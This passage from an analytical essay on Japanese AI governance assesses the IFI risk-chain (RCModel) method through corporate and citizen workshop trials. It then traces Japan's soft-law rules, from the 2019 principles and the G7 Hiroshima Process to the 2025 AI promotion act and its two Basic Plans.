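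The "traceability" control could expose the problem, because it has developers store a comparison of the AI's results by group, which would show 100 passes against 20. The comparison would not show whether the AI was missing good people in group B or whether group B had fewer of them. To find out, the company would have to interview a random sample of the applicants the AI rejected. It would also have to choose a definition of fairness. Equal pass rates and equal chances for qualified people are both reasonable, but a system generally cannot deliver both when the groups differ in how many qualified people they contain. The RCModel gives someone the job of looking for unfairness but leaves the provider to decide what to measure.

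### Fictional cases and company training

IFI developed the method further with Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Services through a joint study group. *Classification of "Values and objectives" and "Risk scenario" of AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2021) sorts the aims and risks of 30 use cases, based on discussions with experts. A new team can use such a classification as a starting point, but it does not measure whether the experts found the risks that later caused problems.

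The study group published 11 worked cases between July 2021 and April 2022, including unstaffed shops, loan screening, cancer diagnosis, a driverless bus and the prediction of reoffending. The electronics company NEC and an industry consortium supplied case studies and other support. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group* page, the cases are fictional and give no assurance about any company or service. They show that the method can be applied to very different services, but none describes a real service whose record anyone could check.

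NEC had been trying the RCModel on its own cases since 2020. Its staff noticed that much of the knowledge about running an AI service existed only in the heads of experienced people, and that stakeholders in different positions disagreed about which risks mattered. They decided to use the method for training. Four trainees attended four workshops between April and July 2022, working in pairs on imaginary services, as Hirohiko Ito and Chihiro Ito (2024) describe in *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel*.

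IFI's event report *NECアカデミー for AI での人材育成プログラム* (2022) describes how two bank employees studied an AI for screening mortgage applications, and two employees of Daikin, an air-conditioner maker, studied one that predicts breakdowns and helps plan repairs. In one of the Daikin pair's scenarios, a local heatwave skews the predictions and too many repair staff go to one area. Their controls included comparing the forecast with past abnormal weather and preparing a manual procedure for the maintenance team. One of them thought the company needed to settle in advance when a person decides and when the AI does, because a person should probably decide during a disaster, but the AI might well be right more often than the staff on ordinary days.

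NEC evaluated the programme by interviewing the trainees and their mentors. They said that the method had helped them notice risks they would otherwise have missed and had shown them why roles must be agreed. This is believable, and the comments were specific. The Daikin pair, for example, realised that they both thought like users and needed a developer to join them. But there were only four trainees, and NEC did not test whether they found more risks than people using a checklist or managed a real service better afterwards.

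The panel at IFI's event raised two objections. Makoto Koizumi, from a council that promotes digital literacy, said that firms also need a concrete account of an AI's benefits if they are to adopt it. Matsumoto agreed, replying that the method starts from the value of a service but that teams should spell out who receives that value, on what budget and over how many years. Hirohiko Ito of NEC asked how far a business can realistically take the analysis. Under Matsumoto and Ema's 2020 proposal, a provider need not reduce every risk and should prefer controls that are effective, affordable and easy to manage. This partly answers Ito's question, but providers still have to judge where to stop.

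### Residents and street cameras

The most ambitious trial applied the method outside companies. Kashiwa-no-ha, a planned "smart city" district about 30 kilometres from Tokyo, was installing 29 AI cameras around its station and a waterside area. The cameras are designed to detect collapsed people, weapons and trespassers, and to count passers-by. They discard the footage immediately to protect privacy. Between May and September 2022, the local urban design centre invited residents to discuss the cameras and invent new uses for them. Matsumoto, Kimura and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Risk Framework for the Use of AI Services Driven by Citizens Themselves*.

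The organisers turned the RCModel into a kind of board game. Participants wrote risks on sticky notes, chose from 47 cards describing possible controls, laid the cards on a large copy of the diagram and drew lines between them. Three groups designed a guide to dog-walking routes, a map of how lively local events were, and public signs showing the neighbourhood's good and bad points. Together, the groups identified 20 risk scenarios.

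Some of these risks came from local knowledge. The dog-walking group worried about allergies and about dividing the neighbourhood between dog owners and people who dislike dogs. The events group feared that people would feel forced to take part. Experts supplied other risks, such as someone adding invisible noise to the images to make a rival's event look dull. Each group also proposed at least one control that was not on the cards. This is decent evidence that residents can use the method and that mixing them with experts produces a richer list. However, the researchers judged the quality of the lists themselves and had no comparison group working without the RCModel.

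IFI's event report *柏の葉アーバンデザインセンター(UDCK)での市民とのまちづくりワークショップへの活用* (2023) adds a survey of the participants. According to Tomoyo Sasao, one of the organisers, they understood the cameras' usefulness better, felt less anxious and trusted the operator more after the workshop. The largest change was in how useful they thought the cameras were to other people. The report gives no figures for these changes. It lists 16 residents, while the 2023 paper lists 13 participants, and one resident remarked that many of them had a background in information systems.

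Lower anxiety about the cameras is good only if it is warranted, and the survey could not show whether it was. The workshop also took place after the town had chosen the cameras, so residents could influence how the town used them but had little say in whether to have them. Sasao similarly thought that people in Japan tend to rush to deploy technology, and she argued that residents should take part while a service is being built.

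A large company, a town and at least one outside researcher used the RCModel between 2020 and 2022. None of the trials followed a working service to see whether it caused fewer unfair decisions, accidents or complaints. A fair test would have several teams assess similar services, some with the RCModel and some with an ordinary checklist, and then compare what went wrong over the next year or two. The evidence so far supports the method as a way to organise a discussion, but its effect on harm is unknown.

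### Limits that its designers acknowledged

In 2020, Matsumoto and Ema acknowledged that the method covers only risks that a team can imagine, so a provider must also be able to recover from surprises. They also acknowledged that it does not supply the governance a firm needs around it, such as policies, trained staff and a decision on how much risk to accept. They thought that independent third-party assessment needed study for services in high-risk fields such as transport, medicine and public infrastructure.

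The 2021 guide partly addresses the first two points. Its periodic reviews let a team add risks it missed, and its chart of roles includes management, lawyers and internal auditors. The guide still lacks third-party assessment. An outside assessor could check a completed set of risk chains, which names each control and the person responsible for it, but would also need access to the running service.

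### Generative AI and agents

At the 2023 event, Masaya Mori of Deloitte predicted that frameworks like this one would become more important as generative AI such as ChatGPT spread. IFI does not appear to have published a version of the RCModel for generative AI or for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves. NEC's June 2024 paper still describes the 38 components.

Much of the method would also apply to AI agents. Someone must still decide what an agent may do, keep records of what it did and be able to stop it, and the diagram already has components for access, traceability and user control. Company A's recruitment AI has one task and gives one of two answers, so a team can list the ways it might fail. But an agent that handles email, purchases and scheduling can fail in many more ways, and it may take different steps each time it does the same job, so a risk chain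 drawn in advance would cover only some of the possible sequences.

The example also assumes that a person sees the AI's output before it takes effect, and the whole "response" stage of the unfairness chain depends on that person. An AI agent may have already sent a message or placed an order by the time anyone sees its output, so the controls would have to come earlier, by limiting the agent's permissions and requiring approval before any step that is hard to undo.

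Company A builds its own model, keeps a year of old versions and decides when to update. Its service description form lists no links to external AI. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model may not control when that model changes, and the agent may deal with other firms' software or other agents. Matsumoto and Ema designed the RCModel for services split among several companies, so agents pose a familiar problem on a larger scale. The problem is harder when the agent chooses some of those partners while it is working, because nobody can agree on responsibilities in advance with a company that is not yet involved.

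## Advice to governments and Japan's voluntary rules

A risk chain can divide work among firms that already deal with one another, but other firms need general rules about what they owe each other. In Japan, the government has mostly written those rules as soft law. Researchers from the University of Tokyo sat on several of the councils that advised on the rules, but the published member lists and minutes do not show which provisions, if any, came from these researchers. IFI's recommendations are easier to trace because they list the people who worked on them.

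### The 2019 principles

The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* starts from three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It then sets out seven principles, on human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. These are mainly for lawmakers and ministries, whereas the JSAI guidelines of 2017 were for researchers. The council left developers and businesses to write more detailed principles of their own, and hoped that countries would agree on these in a non-binding framework.

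Two passages are relevant to later disputes. The human-centred principle says that developers, providers and users share responsibility for the consequences of AI "depending on the nature of the problem", leaving open how to divide that responsibility. The security principle acknowledges that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, and warns against relying on only a few types of AI.

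Osamu Sudoh, a University of Tokyo professor, chaired the 25-member council. Its members included Ema, who was listed under PARI, and two engineering professors from the university, but not Shiroyama. The government adopted the principles on 29 March 2019, three days before PARI merged into IFI.

One clause calls for open dialogue about how people use, adopt and operate AI. Ema's AIR group had been holding similar dialogue since 2014, but many people in the field wanted it, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the group's influence. Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* (2023) applies text analysis to the minutes of eight preparatory sessions held in 2018. It tracks topics from session to session but does not identify who proposed a clause.

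### From the Strategy Council to the Expert Panel

After ChatGPT's release, the government wanted faster advice. Its AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May 2023 and published a provisional summary of the issues 15 days later, according to a timeline by its chair, Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. The 2023 member list has eight people, including three from the university: Matsuo, Yoshihiro Kawahara and Ema, then at IFI. The 2024 list has the same eight, with Ema by then at Tokyo College.

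The council advised the government, while the communications and industry ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and revised them in March 2025, according to a chronology from the Washington think tank CSIS (2025). Matsuo told the Government of Japan (2024) that the country stood between those who promote AI and those who lean toward regulation.

In September 2025 the government set up an Expert Panel on AI Strategy. Its 16 members include all eight members of the Strategy Council, among them Ema and Matsuo, who is again the chair. The membership lists don't show whether the government formally abolished the council, but the panel now does the council's job.

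According to the minutes of the panel's April 2026 meeting, Ema wanted the government's investment targets to include an incentive so that companies earn a return on taking governance seriously, much as some investors favour firms with good environmental records. She argued that companies hesitate to deploy AI partly because questions of ethics, fairness and culture have no single answer, and warned that firms may never get past trials without somewhere to work through those questions. She also asked for a way to bring philosophers, anthropologists and other humanities scholars into the debate, as the EU and Singapore have done.

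Ema's case for voluntary governance differs from the one Shiroyama made in 2023, which rested on speed and flexibility. Ema's proposal depends on investors being able to tell a well-governed company from one that merely publishes good principles, which would require someone to check how companies are governed.

### What the institute told the G7

The Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) published two sets of recommendations in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7. Ema was rapporteur and editor of the first, published in March, and Shiroyama was among those who gave feedback. In it, IFI asked the G7 to respect shared democratic values and the setting in which people use AI, and proposed joint work on standards, human-machine collaboration, public understanding and discussion forums. To get companies to share information about accidents, it suggested rewarding them with certification and creating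 a system for investigating accidents. In an addendum on generative AI, it warned that models trained on other models' output could entrench errors, and that strict early regulation could shut out small firms.

The second, the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), followed in September, after the G7 had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, its talks on generative AI. Ema worked out the paper's content with three outside experts in communications policy, AI and data policy. The Japanese edition lists Shiroyama and Matsuo among those who commented on the draft.

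This text is mostly about how to divide responsibility among eight parties. They include a model's developer, those who train it further, data suppliers, sellers of the service, users, the public and government. A developer should make reasonable disclosures to the next firm and provide filters against improper inputs and outputs. A firm that trains a model should pay its data suppliers fairly. Businesses would settle most of this by contract, but start-ups often build models for much larger companies, so Ema and her colleagues wanted public bodies to watch for unfair terms.

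They did not oppose legislation, but they thought existing rules would be enough where AI only makes a process more efficient. New law might be needed where it is unclear how current law applies, where a system acts without human involvement and responsibility is therefore hard to assign, or where vulnerable people need protection. They also thought any new rule should be easy to revise.

The G7 leaders issued their statement (G7, 2023) on 30 October, along with 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct with 11 actions, all voluntary, for organisations that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide to the documents by an American policy group, lists actions such as identifying risks, monitoring weaknesses after release, reporting publicly and marking the origin of content. The leaders also told ministers to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI and to consult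 academics and civil society. In March, IFI had recommended supporting both bodies, but they were obvious partners for the G7 anyway. The code also concentrates on developers, while much of IFI's September text dealt with firms and users further down the supply chain.

By the time CSIS published *Shaping Global AI Governance*, 49 countries and regions had joined a Friends Group in support of the process. Ayako Takemi, who studies science diplomacy at another University of Tokyo centre and advises the government, recounts in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* that 19 organisations published their first reports under the voluntary code in 2025. The OECD analysed them, and feedback led to a second version of the reporting framework in 2026, simplified so that smaller companies could take part. In March 2026, 190 people from 35 countries and regions met in Tokyo for long small-group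 discussions.

Takemi concludes that questionnaires, meetings and reports gave the participants a shared vocabulary and practices they could compare. That is a gain, and a treaty would probably have taken longer. But only 19 organisations reported, and those that volunteer are likely to be the ones most comfortable with what they have to disclose. The record shows cooperation on disclosure, but counting reports cannot establish whether any organisation changed a dangerous practice because of it.

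### The United Nations and the Deep Learning Association

Ema also served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to WHO's *Professor Arisa Ema* and her own pages. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The members recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange for technical standards, a fund and a network to help poorer countries, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. They did not propose an international agency with enforcement powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. The whole body issued the report, so Ema's membership does not show that she was responsible for any particular recommendation.

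She had a more hands-on role in the Global Partnership on AI, as an expert member of the working group responsible for the workplace surveys. Since the partnership moved under the OECD in 2025, a centre at Japan's national communications research institute has replaced the Ema Laboratory as secretariat. The laboratory still takes part as one of the research groups.

In Japan, Ema sits on the board of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry and research body that Matsuo chaired when he joined the 2019 council. A JDLA study group proposed an "AI governance ecosystem", which the Institute for Future Initiatives described in its March 2023 recommendations. Under this proposal, a company would not be the only judge of its own AI. Auditors and insurers would examine it from outside, staff would have a channel for reporting problems, and an independent committee would investigate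 accidents. This would provide some of the outside checking that the RCModel lacked.

In May 2023, JDLA published a more practical document, a template for workplace rules on generative AI. Organisations can adapt the template, which covers what staff may type into a system, such as personal or confidential data, and the risks of using the output, such as breaching copyright. Ema has a say in the association's direction as a board member, but that does not show that she drafted either document.

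### Why firms follow rules that nobody enforces

Ema and her co-authors sorted rules by who makes them and whether the state enforces them. Their table, slightly shortened, shows how much lies outside the law:

| Who makes the rule | The state enforces it | The state does not enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislation, some guidelines | Other guidelines, administrative guidance |
| Industry | Mandatory standards backed by law | Industry guidelines and standards, company policies |
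| Civic groups, academics and others | Customary law | Markets, investment, norms, reputation |

They added that guidelines strongly influence Japanese businesses even when nobody can enforce them. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo's Kavli Institute explain why in a 2026 review in the journal *Risk Sciences*. According to *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, a summary by the journal's publisher, KeAi Publishing, they point first to administrative guidance, the long-standing practice by which ministries steer companies with recommendations. Companies also care about compliance and their reputations, and ministries work closely with organised business.

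A company usually has reason to follow a ministry's recommendation, because it may need a permit, a subsidy or a favourable reading of a rule from the same ministry next year. This pressure should be weaker on a foreign developer that needs little from Japanese ministries. At the April panel meeting, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka described the AI Guidelines for Business as the compass for Japanese companies' governance. These accounts of how firms behave are informed, but none of them measures compliance.

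### The 2025 act and its two plans

The Diet passed an AI promotion act on 28 May 2025. The act has no penalties, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* is only half right to call it a shift from soft law to a formal legislative framework. In the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, while citizens need only endeavour to. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines, and Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give guidance and advice based on the results.

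According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, Article 16 also allows the government to publicly name a business that breaches its duties. The article mentions only providing information and "other necessary measures", not naming. If this interpretation is correct, the act gives the existing reputational pressure a legal basis.

The act also created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, under the prime minister, to draft a national Basic Plan. The act took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*. The Article 13 guidelines followed on 19 December. According to the law firm White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, they recommend matching precautions to risk, involving stakeholders, covering an AI system's whole life and responding quickly. The Cabinet approved the first Basic Plan on 23 December.

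That plan lasted less than seven months. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that officials revised it because AI was advancing quickly, and that they were concerned about cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Cabinet approved the new version on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

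The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) adopts "responsible agile governance". Under this approach, ministries are to keep reviewing their rules, including the AI act. Engineers are to build controls into AI systems, and organisations are to settle who is responsible for what. The government also promises more technical staff for the AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, so that it can test the most capable models for threats to national security. Officials will examine who should pay when an AI agent causes damage and reconsider the 2019 Social Principles. They expect to revise the plan about once a year.

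At the April meeting, Naoto Ikugai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, said ministries should inspect and revise their own AI measures, and the July plan includes a mechanism to encourage that. The idea may have come from officials, who had opened the meeting by presenting their own list of issues. The plan's governance measures do not include Ema's investment incentive.

Wang and Yokoyama found mixed results on adoption, the act's main aim. Personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the act passed, and trials within firms approached international levels, but the gap between large and small companies in actual deployment did not narrow. Wang and Yokoyama attribute this to small firms' lack of money, technical staff and managerial authority to redesign their work. Ema's explanation in April, unresolved ethical worries, is compatible with theirs but calls for a different remedy,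 because a forum on ethics will not fund new computer systems.

### Rare and severe events

Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare, very damaging events, because reputation depends on repeated experience. If a shopping assistant misleads customers every week, they complain and the company's reputation suffers. But a company that skips a precaution against a once-in-a-century disaster can't be told apart from a careful one for decades.

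This problem is worse when a disaster could cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 1 billion yen a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the disaster would cost the public 10 trillion yen, the precaution is worth an average of 5 billion yen a year, five times its cost. But if the company is worth 500 billion yen, its owners can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves them an average of only 250 million yen a year, less than it costs. The threat of lawsuits is limited in the same way, because the company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

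Ema and her colleagues pointed out in 2023 that insurers can cover a harm only if someone can estimate its probability. For harms whose probability nobody can estimate, the Institute for Future Initiatives proposed trials to explore the risk before the first disaster and support for accident investigation afterwards. It also presented a victims' fund as an option for useful AI that was known to cause some accidents.

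Supporters of soft law can fairly reply that binding rules miss rare events too. Japan required licences for its nuclear plants, but this did not prevent the Fukushima accident. A detailed AI statute passed in 2025 might well not have covered the kind of cyberattack that forced the new plan, and amending it would have taken longer than a Cabinet decision.

But quick revision helps only if officials hear about a danger in time, and the Japanese system is weak on this point. Ikugai told the panel that companies supply information under Article 16 voluntarily, and asked how the government could make its requests more effective. The strongest case for binding law is therefore limited to a duty to report serious incidents and a duty to let the AI Safety Institute test the most capable models before release. Most other rules could stay voluntary, which would fit Shiroyama's expectation that governments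 will combine binding and voluntary rules. Miho Naganuma of NEC gave the business side's answer in a written comment to the panel. She argued that companies were already improving by themselves, and that any scheme for sharing information about AI should not duplicate the one for cybersecurity.

The government could still tighten or loosen its rules on AI. Wang and Yokoyama fear that a law written to promote AI will make later regulation harder to pass. But they see the yearly revision of the plan, which has already continued through a change of prime minister, as a way to adjust without amending the act. A plan can redirect ministries and money, but the government would need a statute to penalise a company. Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) reported that the government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for AI a week before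 the Cabinet approved the second plan. Its stated purpose was to speed up the use of AI at work, so the overhaul may remove more rules than it adds.
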